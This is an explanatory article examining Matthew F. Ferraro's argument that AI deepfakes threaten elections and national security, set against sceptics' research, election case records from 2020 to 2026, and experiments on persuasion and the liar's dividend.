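# Matthew F. Ferraro on deepfakes as a threat to elections and national security

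## Ferraro's argument that deepfakes threaten national security and elections

Matthew F. Ferraro is an American lawyer and former intelligence officer who has written and spoken about deepfakes since 2019. A deepfake is realistic audio, image or video that someone has made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) to show something that did not happen, such as a candidate taking a bribe or a president declaring war. Ferraro thinks deepfakes make disinformation (falsehoods spread deliberately to influence what people believe) more dangerous to elections and national security. He has made that case in articles, podcasts, a television documentary and advice to corporate clients, among other places, and much of it concerns companies more than voters.

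Ferraro came to deepfakes from intelligence work. He held staff posts from 2006 to 2009 at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, and was a CIA intelligence officer in 2009 and 2010, according to *Matthew F. Ferraro*, his biography at Crowell & Moring, the law firm where he is now a partner. After earning a law degree at Stanford and clerking for three federal judges, he practised at WilmerHale, an international law firm. From 2023 to 2025 he advised the Secretary of Homeland Security on cybersecurity and emerging technology, and for the later part of that time he also ran the department's advisory board on AI safety and security. He joined Crowell & Moring in June 2025.

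### Making a deepfake

Deepfake software learns a face or a voice from examples. It uses a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. The computer feeds the network pictures of one person and repeatedly corrects the settings until the network can produce that person's face at any angle and with any expression. A method common when Ferraro began writing, called a generative adversarial network, used two networks. One produced a picture, the other classified it as real or forged, and both adjusted after every round, so the forgeries kept improving. The research company NSI (2019) likened the two networks to a counterfeiter and a police officer.

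The best-known example from those years is a set of TikTok videos of the actor Tom Cruise. Kahn (2021), in *Here’s who created those viral Tom Cruise deepfake videos*, traced them to Chris Umé, a Belgian visual-effects specialist. Umé explained his process in *American Deepfake*, a 2021 documentary by the Australian television program Foreign Correspondent. He gathered about 6,700 images of Cruise and spent two and a half months preparing the model. Miles Fisher, a Cruise impersonator, acted the scenes. Each video then took two or three days of further training and up to 24 hours of frame-by-frame repair. Later that year, Ferraro pointed out on a Forcepoint podcast, *The Ransomware Attack Whack-a-Mole Conundrum*, that Fisher's resemblance to Cruise reduced the work considerably because the software had to replace only the part of the face between the lips and the hairline.

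Forging now takes far less work than that. Many newer systems generate a picture or video from random noise, guided by a typed description, and require no impersonator.

### What counts as a deepfake

Ferraro's definition has narrowed over the years. In a survey of proposed laws from September 2019, WilmerHale's *Deepfake Legislation* (2019), he defined deepfakes as "false yet highly realistic artificial intelligence-created video, audio and text". Three things matter in that wording: AI made the item, its content is false, and it looks or sounds real. The maker's purpose does not come into it. It was still absent in August 2021, when WilmerHale (2021) quoted him describing a deepfake as synthetic media that AI has either manipulated or created outright. (Synthetic media is the neutral term for anything AI generates or alters, harmless or not.)

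In *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro*, given to the US Senate, Ferraro (2026) made purpose central to his definition of deepfakes. He reserved the word for realistic AI media "used maliciously as disinformation", citing a 2020 book by Nina Schick, a writer on technology and geopolitics. Schick had given the same definition on a March 2021 podcast with Ferraro. He spoke there of "positive use cases for deepfakes", which contradicts her definition.

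Umé's Cruise parodies are deepfakes under the 2019 definition, since AI made them and they convincingly show Cruise doing things he never did. They are not deepfakes under the 2026 definition, because Umé meant to entertain. The videos appeared under the account name @deeptomcruise, which Ferraro called a disclosure that the footage was phony, although Kahn noted that the posts carried no explanation or credits. If a stranger downloaded a clip, dropped the account name and passed it off as genuine to smear Cruise, the same file would become a deepfake under the 2026 definition.

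The change in wording affects how to read claims about deepfakes in elections. Before the 2020 election, the American non-profit Represent.Us commissioned parodies of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un to encourage people to vote. A tally of election deepfakes based on the 2019 wording would include these parodies, but one based on the 2026 wording would record only abuses. The narrower tally is a better measure of malice, but compiling it requires more than inspecting the files, and it doesn't measure whether the fakes persuaded anyone.

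### The argument from foreign disinformation

Ferraro's fullest account of the foreign threat is an article he wrote with Preston Golson, a former CIA analyst and spokesperson, for the national security site Lawfare in March 2020. Ferraro and Golson (2020), in *The Next Gray Zone Conflict*, deal with hostile acts that fall between diplomacy and war. They do not lay out their reasoning as a formal argument, but together with Ferraro's other writing of that spring it comes to this:

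1. Convincing forgeries are becoming cheap and easy to make.
2. Many governments already run disinformation units. Ferraro and Golson cite an Oxford University count of more than 70 countries.
3. Governments struggle to deter these campaigns, because the sponsor can deny them and investigators have trouble proving who was responsible.
4. Realistic fake video and audio trick people into doubting their own eyes and ears.
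5. Deepfakes will therefore make foreign campaigns more dangerous.

Ferraro and Golson's opening example is RT America, a television channel backed by the Russian state. For years it broadcast reports, with no scientific basis, that linked 5G mobile technology to brain cancer, autism and Alzheimer's disease. They think the aim was probably to spread doubt about a technology in which Russia could not compete. The case is good evidence that a state will use falsehood for economic advantage, but it gives little support to the point about deniability, since RT's Russian backing was publicly known.

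In a hoax at Thanksgiving 2015, someone using the name "Alice Norton" wrote on a cooking website that her family had fallen ill after eating a turkey linked to Koch's, a small Pennsylvania farm. Thousands of social media posts made similar claims. An article on a website for African American readers claimed that 200 people were in critical condition in New York, a Wikipedia page about the supposed outbreak appeared, and someone filed a complaint with the Department of Agriculture. The farm began a food-safety review before it realised that the story was false. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran false online identities, had spread some of the stories. The farm's president suspected that the hoaxers had confused his business with the politically active Koch brothers, who have no connection to it.

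Neither case involved a deepfake. Ferraro and Golson's deepfake example is hypothetical, with a Chinese carmaker publicising a forged video of an American self-driving car crashing horribly. They add that a Russian company had already staged an electric car accident as a publicity stunt and that several news outlets ran the footage as real. Hodge (2020) appears to describe the same stunt in *Fake Facts*, where the robotics firm Promobot made it look as though a Tesla had knocked over one of its robots at a Las Vegas trade show. Promobot used a real car and a real robot, so the stunt was a cheap fake, the usual name for deceptive media made without AI. It shows that false video can fool journalists, but also that a forger may not need AI to do it.

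Ferraro knew that his claim about deepfakes was a forecast. Less than two weeks later, he wrote in *Through A Straw Darkly* (2020) that the most convincing deepfakes of politicians and celebrities were "still largely in the future". The forecast also conflates two harms. One is that people believe a fake, as they must for the crash video to work. The other is that people come to doubt what they see, which can lead them to reject a genuine recording. A foreign state might want either result, but evidence that deepfakes cause one doesn't show that they cause the other.

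The Lawfare article is about disinformation attacks on companies, and it advises businesses and the agencies that work with them. Most of its six reasons for expecting more such attacks are commercial or practical. For instance, disinformation can protect a rival country's favoured industries and costs little to produce. The fifth reason is the one that bears on elections. Ferraro and Golson argue that disinformation against private firms can stir up dissent and weaken public faith in democracy, because some brands represent the nation and attacking them is a way to attack the nation by proxy. They cite an American intelligence assessment that Russia pursues this as a strategic aim. They also describe the turkey hoax as practice for Russia's campaign around the 2016 election.

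However, an assessment of Russia's goals doesn't show whether Russia achieved them. Ferraro and Golson give no evidence that the turkey hoax, or the years of reporting on 5G, lowered anyone's trust in elections. The claim that damaging companies also damages democracy is plausible, but it is the least supported step in the article's argument.

### What he said about elections and war in 2021 and 2022

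Ferraro spoke about elections much more directly after January 6, 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress from certifying Joe Biden's victory. He discussed the attack that March with Schick and his colleague Jason Chipman in WilmerHale's *Deepfakes and Disinformation*. He said the rioters were in effect victims of a very basic kind of disinformation, written and spoken lies about fraud and the vice president's powers. He asked listeners to imagine believable video as well. One clip might show an election worker in a Biden T-shirt shredding Trump ballots. Another, supposedly filmed undercover, might show the Democrats Nancy Pelosi and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez plotting to steal the election. Ferraro thought such videos would have made the delusion "much more broadly shared and much harder to shake".

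January 6 supports only part of this claim about how much video adds. The attack showed that false beliefs about an election can lead people to violence. But by Ferraro's own account words were enough to do that, so the attack doesn't show how many people who didn't believe the speeches would have believed a shredding video.

Ferraro also worried about machine-written text. He said that anyone who could generate millions of posts that each seemed to come from a different person could change how the public sees a company or a politician. Such posts deceive by making it look as if many people agree, so no single post needs to be convincing.

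Ferraro went further in June 2021, when he told the Australian television program Foreign Correspondent that deepfakes were "a fundamental threat to democracy" and to any civilisation that relies on the truth. He warned that January 6 might be only the beginning, because people would soon be able to order a synthetic reality that suited their politics, and partisan hatred would deepen. He expected video evidence to become like an abstract painting, in which each viewer finds their own meaning.

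Ferraro gives his most detailed national security scenario in the same interview. In it, relations between the United States and North Korea are at a low point, perhaps during a military exercise with South Korea. Hackers who have had secret access to the White House Twitter account for months use it to post a deepfake of President Biden announcing a missile strike on the North. Tens of millions of people see it before the White House understands what has happened. North Korea's leaders cannot be sure whether the video is real, decide they cannot risk waiting, and fire on Seoul, killing millions.

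The plot could work even if North Korea's leaders doubt that the video is real. When Ferraro told the story again on Forcepoint's podcast, he had the regime suspect only a 10 percent chance that the announcement was genuine. Even a small chance may seem too large to ignore if being wrong means the end of the regime. The deepfake is only one part of what he called a compound attack. Much of its authority comes from the stolen account, and a written announcement from the same account could cause some of the same alarm. The plot also requires a crisis already under way, and North Korea's commanders must act before a denial reaches them or they notice that no missiles are coming. Ferraro presented it as a worst case, and it is more useful for showing how a forgery could matter in minutes than for judging how likely that is.

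Ferraro also argued in the interview that states have an advantage over hobbyists. Umé had needed months to train his Cruise model, but Ferraro said Chinese military intelligence could put 10,000 hours of work into a deepfake tomorrow. As the tools get cheaper, a state's larger budget gives it less of an advantage in making the fake. Its remaining advantages are in the other parts of his scenario: the hacked account, the patience and the timing.

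Ferraro returned to elections in June 2022 on the American Bar Association's podcast *National Security Law Today*. According to WilmerHale (2022), the episode covered how synthetic media might alter public perception during election cycles, whether existing laws deal with the threat, and how to fight malicious uses while respecting First Amendment protections for free speech. The programme's notes, National Security Law Today's *Deepfakes and the Dangers of Synthetic Media with Matthew Ferraro*, pose the same topics as questions. Neither source includes his answers, so they show that he was still addressing elections in 2022, but not whether his view had changed.

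### From politics to business to fraud

Ferraro often opened with politics before turning to business. In *Fake news threatens our businesses, not just our politics*, Ferraro and Chipman (2019) began with the coming presidential campaign and an official warning about foreign influence, then turned to markets. That June, Ferraro wrote for CNN about a video of Pelosi slowed down to make her seem to slur her words. In WilmerHale's excerpt, he wrote that politicians had already raised the alarm about politics, but that the danger to corporations and brands got less attention. That autumn, he focused on elections in a Law360 article on a new Texas law against election deepfakes.

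By March 2020 Ferraro's main subject had become business. *Identifying the Legal and Business Risks of Disinformation and Deepfakes* (Ferraro, Chipman and Preston, 2020) describes eleven kinds of risk for companies, from extortion to forged court evidence, and mentions elections only when listing state laws. This focus reflected both his clients' needs and his argument that spring that the public paid too much attention to fakes of candidates and celebrities and too little to the rest of the problem. In his 2021 interviews he again emphasized politics, but in April 2022 he treated a deepfake of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, chiefly as a lesson for corporate executives.

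*Matthew F. Ferraro In The News*, a list kept by George Mason University's National Security Institute, where he is a senior fellow, has no entries between March 2024 and March 2026, a period that includes the 2024 presidential election. WilmerHale reissued the podcast with Schick before that vote, but Ferraro had left the firm by then and his remarks were three years old. He was working at Homeland Security at the time, but the department's statements about the election are not evidence of his personal views.

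Ferraro testified about fraud against older people before the Senate Special Committee on Aging on July 29, 2026, speaking for himself and not for his firm or former employers. He described fake doctors selling supplements, cloned voices of relatives begging for ransom, and invented lovers asking for money. He repeated one part of his 2020 argument in stronger form, telling the senators that nearly anyone can now get the technology, often for free. He also distinguished scams that target one victim at a time from "broadcast falsity", in which a forger impersonates a trusted figure and sends the same message to everyone. A fake speech by a candidate would fit the second description, but the testimony does not discuss elections. A footnote names two other harms outside the hearing's scope, sexual imagery made without consent and false identities used to get remote jobs, but does not mention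 election interference. Since the hearing was about fraud against older Americans, the omission is weak evidence that he has changed his mind.

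## The sceptics' case and the record of elections from 2020 to 2026

Ferraro encountered the main objection to his view early. At a New York University conference on deepfakes in March 2020, Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said that focusing on deepfakes alone was "like looking through a straw". Wizner accepted that deepfakes were a real problem, but thought bogus stories and other simple tricks were too. He cited fake ACLU fliers about immigrants' rights that had recently circulated in immigrant communities.

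Ferraro largely agreed in his essay about the conference that April. The pandemic had just set off a wave of false stories about the virus and its cures. He wrote that people who thought of disinformation only as fake news about candidates or realistic videos of politicians had a partial understanding of it.

Ferraro and the sceptics therefore agree that simple deception does harm, but they disagree about how much AI adds to that harm. Ferraro expected realistic video to make disinformation much worse. The sceptics think a forger will do about as much damage to an election with AI as without it.

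Some early sceptics relied on weaker arguments. *All's Clear for Deepfakes*, a 2020 Lawfare reply to two of them, reports that Giles thought the public had heard so much about deepfakes that nobody would fall for them, while Tim Hwang expected detection to improve as forgeries multiplied. Neither prediction has held up well. In later experiments, deepfakes fooled large minorities of viewers. The Brennan Center, an American legal policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even their own, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Chatbots are not specialist detectors, but they are what many voters have available.

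### Whether a forger needs AI

The slowed-down Pelosi video that Ferraro wrote about in 2019 was made without AI. The journalist Mathew Ingram noted that some people called it a "cheapfake" because the manipulation was obvious. It still caused alarm about the coming election.

To assess how much AI mattered in the 2024 elections, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's worldwide database of political AI content. Their study, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A California candidate with laryngitis, for instance, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that similar content made without AI, using a video editor or voice actor, would have cost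 no more than a few hundred dollars.

The 39 harmless cases don't count against Ferraro under his 2026 definition, which covers only malicious fakes. The cost estimates and the figures on how often people used cheap fakes are more of a problem for him. In one cheap fake from India, someone cut the word "not" out of a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI content among the falsehoods it documented about the 2024 US election. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes outnumbered deepfakes by more than 20 to one.

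A few hundred dollars is little to spend on one video for a national audience, but the cost would add up for a forger who wanted a different video for every town. Speakers at the 2020 conference worried about this kind of campaign because they thought disinformation aimed at a small electorate, such as the voters in a school board race, could do serious harm if someone produced it in bulk. A database of 78 known cases worldwide is a weak test of that worry.

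### Demand and reach

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) also argue, in *Misinformation reloaded?*, a commentary on earlier research, that demand limits the spread of falsehood more than supply does. They point out that the internet already holds far more false material than anyone reads, and that the average user sees very little of it. A small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions consumes most of it because they look for it. By this argument, using AI to produce more falsehoods doesn't give people more time or desire to read them.

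They also consider whether AI might make falsehoods more appealing. AI can improve honest journalism too, and people see far more reliable news than false news. Citing earlier calculations, they estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to benefit more overall. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, and that AI might do more harm elsewhere.

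Two of the three returned to the subject after the elections of 2024. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, draw on research into how hard it is to change votes by any means:

- Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on American campaigning and ran nine more. In both sets, the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on whom people chose in general elections was zero.
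- Another team showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months. The ads had very small effects on turnout.
- A third group removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. It detected no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

These large studies make it hard to believe that one more video would usually swing a national election. But they tested ordinary advertising, in which viewers often know who is speaking and both sides buy airtime. The results apply only in part to a forged video of a candidate taking a bribe, which would give viewers false information in what seemed to be a neutral recording.

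The argument about demand also fits one of Ferraro's fears. If falsehoods mostly reach partisans who already want to believe them, they may change few votes, but the attack on the Capitol did not require many people. In discussing January 6, Ferraro claimed that video would make a false belief in fraud harder to shake. The sceptics can reply that speeches and posts had already met the demand for that belief. Studies of how advertising affects the average voter don't show which side is right. They also don't apply to his North Korea scenario, where a hacked White House account provides the audience and the viewers who matter are a handful of commanders.

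### Experiments on persuasion

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested whether fake video deceives people more than other fakes do. In autumn 2020 they ran two survey experiments with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans. They worked with a professional actor and industry partners to make deepfakes of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a candidate in that year's Democratic primary, in invented scandals. Participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real news. Some feeds also contained one of these scandals, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or a skit by an impersonator. Others contained an ordinary attack ad or nothing extra.

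The video and the text each deceived 42 percent of their audiences, and the audio deceived 44 percent, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video lowered opinions of Warren slightly more than the audio and text did. Both differences could be due to chance. The attack ad lowered opinions of her about as much as the video did.

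In the second experiment, the same people tried to pick out the deepfakes in a feed of eight news clips. Only 21 percent spotted a fake in which Hillary Clinton made a bland point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89 percent spotted one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation. This is a problem for Ferraro, who imagined sensational videos, such as one of Pelosi plotting to steal an election. However, participants were more willing to believe a scandal about the other party, and the audience he had in mind already distrusted Pelosi.

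Later experiments are less favourable to the sceptics. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested 2,085 people with fakes that suggested a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. Fake videos substantially damaged the politician's reputation, but text-only fakes did not, which contradicts the finding that text works as well as video. However, simple video edits also did damage, which supports the view that forgers do not need AI.

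A deepfake may also hurt its target without convincing anyone. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2021 study by Michael Hameleers and colleagues of more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults. One of the study's videos made Pelosi appear to support the Capitol riot. People who liked the politician in the video thought less of them afterwards, even when they doubted that the video was real. A second viewing strengthened this effect among Americans. The videos did not change viewers' broader politics, and Americans who watched the Pelosi video did not start supporting the riot. Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* describes another experiment, in which a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Trump left viewers unsure what they had seen but did not persuade them that Obama had said it.

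Most of these experiments expose people to a fake once or twice. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, on a study by Gillian Murphy and colleagues, points out that real falsehoods often recur, seemingly from separate sources. The tools have also improved since 2020 and 2021. Written lies were already as realistic as they could be, so better technology can only make video more convincing relative to text. The gain may be small, since Barari and colleagues used professionally made fakes, but their result doesn't settle what today's video can do.

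### The 2020 election

In September 2019 the legal scholar Danielle Citron warned that deepfakes could undermine the 2020 presidential election. Boston University's *LAW's Danielle Citron Warns That Deepfake Videos Could Undermine the 2020 Election* (2019) reports that she had co-written an eight-point emergency plan and wanted every candidate to adopt it. The feared wave of deepfakes did not come. The journalism site Nieman Lab explained that truly convincing deepfakes were still hard to produce and that liars had easier methods, such as simple video edits and made-up quotes pasted onto a photograph.

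Foreign governments also spread disinformation without deepfakes. In its declassified assessment of the 2020 election, the US intelligence community described a Russian campaign that relied on proxies linked to Russian intelligence, who passed misleading claims about Joe Biden to American media organisations, officials and prominent figures, some of them close to Trump. This fits both Ferraro's view that hostile states use disinformation against American elections and the sceptics' view that a trusted messenger matters more than a realistic forgery.

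The 2020 election is only a modest test of Ferraro's forecast, and the elections of 2024 and 2026 are better ones, because he said in spring 2020 that the best deepfakes were still to come.

### The New Hampshire robocall

The best-documented American case began on the morning of Saturday, January 20, 2024, three days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician. About 75 minutes later, the magician sent back two recordings in Biden's voice, made with software from ElevenLabs. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. These details come from the Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which fined Kramer. The magician later said the audio took him 20 minutes and cost $1 to make, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

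The recording dismissed the primary with one of Biden's favourite phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey". It then told Democrats to save their votes for November, although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in the general election. Kramer gave a commercial calling firm a list of likely Democratic voters. For the false caller ID, he used a former state party chair's number, which he found in public campaign filings. The former chair was helping to run a campaign for voters to write Biden's name on the ballot. Kramer chose a local number because he thought people would be more likely to answer it. By 7:12 on Sunday evening the firm had placed 9,581 calls.

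AI made this operation quick and let a consultant with no technical skill imitate a president's voice. But most of the work involved the voter list, the calling firm and the borrowed number. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that Kramer could have hired a voice impersonator just as easily. They also doubt that many people believed the president was phoning to tell them not to vote. Biden, whose name was not on the ballot, won the primary on write-in votes, but his win doesn't show how many people stayed at home.

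Investigators found Kramer within weeks, partly because he had used commercial firms that kept records, but punishing him was harder. The FCC fined him $6 million in September 2024 for the false caller ID, an offence that does not depend on what the call says. At his criminal trial, Kramer testified that he had meant the call as a warning about AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was a straw poll because the national party had not approved it, and that the message never gave Biden's name. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22 charges, half for voter suppression and half for impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, had already agreed to pay $1 million.

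The League of Women Voters, a voting-rights group, and three voters also sued Kramer, who did not appear in court. In November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay the voters $22,500, and he told a reporter that he would not, according to Insurance Journal (2025). He has also refused to pay the FCC. The judge permanently barred him from running similar schemes, said Free Speech For People, a legal group that represented the plaintiffs.

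### The rest of 2024

Ferraro appears to have made no public statement about the 2024 election, either while at Homeland Security or since, so his forecast has to be compared with the record without his own account of it.

In September 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told reporters that Russia had produced more AI content about the US election than any other country. Iran had used AI to write social media posts and fake news articles. China was using it to inflame American divisions, but not to favour a presidential candidate. Its officials thought AI was speeding up influence operations without transforming them. They also blamed Russia for a staged video in which an actress falsely accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run.

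Researchers elsewhere counted few cases. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 16 viral examples of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the 2024 British general election, and 11 in that year's European Union and French elections combined. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive two of the biggest falsehoods in the final weeks of the US campaign, the stories about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. But a researcher named Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes had stirred up partisan hostility, "seemingly quite effectively", and had helped to cement false impressions of candidates.

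These counts have limits. A count of viral cases doesn't measure how the fakes affected the people who saw them, and the Turing researchers themselves said that data on how voters respond was scarce. A count also misses fakes shared in private messages, and the most successful fake might be one that nobody has exposed. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that their database may have many gaps, though they note that another list, from the German Marshall Fund, had only 133 entries. The counts also reflect the tools of 2024. The philosopher Tom Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, thinks a deepfake can sway large numbers of people only if it is well timed and captures the attention of a scattered online audience. Any one fake is therefore unlikely to succeed, but a single success might be enough to change the result of a close race.

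None of this shows that hidden deepfakes changed an election. Anyone who claims they did needs evidence, and a gap in the data isn't evidence. But because of that gap, the 2024 record is stronger evidence against many effective fakes than against a few.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) challenges the sceptics' usual explanation for why deceptive deepfakes were scarce in these elections, which is that quality, cost and distribution hold them back. The paper found that, to limit legal and reputational risks, political consultants, influencers and other creators often made their use of AI obvious or used it to promote someone. If that is right, deceptive deepfakes were scarce partly because people feared the consequences, and could become more common if that fear fades.

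### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI much more openly in the midterm elections of November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 ads that cycle with AI-generated material. Most did not disclose this to viewers, and many came from Republican campaigns and their allies, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, used a deepfake ad from the Texas race between Ken Paxton and James Talarico to illustrate experts' fear that voters would start doubting real footage as well. Solender (2026) reported in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* that attack ads elsewhere included defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

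The Wesleyan figure of 220 covers any ad with AI-generated material, whether or not it deceives anyone. Comparing it with the 78 cases of 2024 therefore doesn't show that deepfakes tripled. The change was that campaigns were now paying for them. Simon and his colleagues think that reaching people is the hard part, but a campaign can buy airtime. Their evidence that political ads barely change how people vote still applies, perhaps more directly than before, because these fakes were political ads.

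Ten days before the vote, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the effect of these ads was "yet to be seen". The election results alone can't reveal that effect, since they don't show how people would have voted without the ads.

The ads also came from American politicians, whereas Ferraro's argument in 2020 was about foreign states. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) relayed a warning from the legal forum Just Security that AI might be a greater danger in 2026 than in 2024. The clearest foreign case that autumn involved text rather than video. In October OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. The operatives had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around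 the world, and Ahmed quotes a Clemson University researcher, Darren Linvill, as saying that legitimate outlets had published some of the work. This resembles Ferraro's 2021 warning about machine-written text from people who don't exist. Using real outlets also let the Iranians reach readers without building an audience of their own.

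## Dismissing real evidence as fake, or the liar's dividend

Ferraro and the sceptics argue mostly about whether people believe forgeries. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), a survey of the technology's dangers, the law professors Danielle Citron and Bobby Chesney described the opposite problem. They called the benefit a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake the "liar's dividend".

Suppose a genuine recording shows a candidate taking a bribe. Voters know from the news that software can forge such a recording, and the candidate says this one is forged. Some voters can't tell who is right and withhold judgment, so the candidate loses less support. Chesney and Citron concluded that the liar's dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. They also thought deepfakes would give people a convenient excuse to ignore facts they disliked.

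The liar's dividend comes from disputing the evidence, whereas an ordinary denial, such as "I never took the money", disputes the event itself. It depends on the audience knowing that forgery is possible. It also differs from general distrust of the media, which doesn't require anyone to lie. Someone who thinks all news is invented would doubt a video of a candidate taking a bribe before the candidate responded to it.

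### How Ferraro uses the idea

Ferraro takes his main political example from Mounir Ibrahim, a former American diplomat he interviewed at the New York University conference in March 2020. As Ferraro retold it that April, Ibrahim said the liar's dividend had helped to stall intervention in Syria, because the authorities in Damascus simply claimed that incriminating images were fake.

Ferraro gave no dates, but Ibrahim's career suggests some. Ibrahim served in Syria in 2010 and 2011 and at the US Mission to the United Nations from 2015 to 2017, according to the Middle East Institute's *Mounir Ibrahim*. The word "deepfake" came into use in late 2017. If Ibrahim was describing what he saw as a diplomat, the Syrian government was dismissing real evidence as fake before most people had heard of deepfakes.

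Other accounts support the early date. The French journal La Vie des idées (2021) describes how the Syrian regime presented some images as proof and questioned the authenticity of others. In 2017 President Bashar al-Assad dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying, "You can forge anything these days."

The Syrian case therefore shows that the tactic doesn't need AI. It is weaker evidence that the tactic worked, because foreign governments had many reasons to stay out of the war, and Ferraro doesn't identify any official in his summary who hesitated because of doubts about an image. Ibrahim also has a commercial interest in the subject, since he works for Truepic, an image authentication company, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mounir Ibrahim*.

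Ferraro and Gurney (2022), in *The Other Side Says Your Evidence Is A Deepfake. Now What?*, later described American court cases against two defendants charged over the January 6 attack. One of them, Joshua Doolin, refused to accept that YouTube videos of the riot were authentic. He cited deepfakes of Barack Obama and a manipulated video of Nancy Pelosi from 2019. Prosecutors replied that the footage matched recordings from police body cameras and the Capitol's surveillance. The judge had not ruled when the article appeared.

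The other defendant, Guy Reffitt, had worn a helmet camera during the attack. His lawyer asked an FBI agent whether she had checked the images for deepfakes. She had not, and said she was "woefully underprepared" to answer questions on the subject. The jury still convicted Reffitt on all five counts.

In March 2021, a Pennsylvania district attorney accused a woman of spreading deepfakes that showed her daughter's cheerleading teammates drinking and vaping. Two months later, the police conceded that they could not show the videos were fake. Ferraro and Gurney think the videos were probably real, and that the students and their parents called them deepfakes to avoid embarrassment.

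Starling Lab (2026) found that very few deepfakes had turned up in court, but that parties were still calling damning real evidence fake without offering any support. Courts have ways to deal with such claims. The judge in Reffitt's trial asked his lawyer for a good-faith reason for the questions, and prosecutors in the January 6 cases could match dozens of recordings of the same moment. But a candidate can call a video fake without giving a judge a reason, and people may vote before anyone has checked it.

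In his 2026 Senate testimony, Ferraro warned that when no media seems real, "skepticism can lead to cynicism and even nihilism." He was describing general distrust rather than the liar's dividend. He told the senators that this reaction was unnecessary, and put public education first among his recommendations.

### Experiments on false claims of fakery

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether dismissing real evidence as fake helps politicians. Between February 2021 and November 2022 they ran five online survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In three of the surveys everyone read about the scandal. In the other two, about half watched a clip of roughly ten seconds instead.

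In four of the surveys, some participants then saw no response from the politician. Others saw a statement, written by the researchers, that called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version drew on Assad's remark and exploited uncertainty about what is true. The other blamed the politician's opponents, to rally supporters. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

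The table shows how much each claim raised support compared with silence in the two surveys that used both text and video. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists usually call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| The politician's claim | Text, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
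|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can be sure what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| My opponents are behind this | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear gain | 0.14 |

In February 2021, 44 percent of those who read about a politician's scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who saw a false claim that the story was fake, 32 to 34 percent said so. Chesney and Citron had expected people to use deepfakes as an excuse to believe what suited them, but the false claims also won over some members of the opposing party.

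Video was much harder to dismiss. Schiff and colleagues think this is because people tend to believe what they see, but acknowledge that the wording may also have contributed. The politician only had to deny a story when the evidence was text, but had to allege that someone had made a deepfake when it was video, which may be harder to believe.

The only gain against video came in the later survey. By then the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 to 8 percent, which fits Chesney and Citron's prediction. But the researchers had also switched participant pools and ran the survey just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. One positive result out of four isn't enough to establish a trend, but it leaves open what would happen now that convincing AI video is common.

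Another of the surveys, with 2,996 people, compared three responses to written reports: the claim that played on uncertainty, a flat denial and an apology. The claim raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than the apology. It beat the flat denial by only 0.06, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiments therefore show that lying about a written report can raise support, but not that calling it fake works better than simply denying it. Schiff and colleagues suggest that flat denials may also work better now that people know how much false information is around, but their study could not test this.

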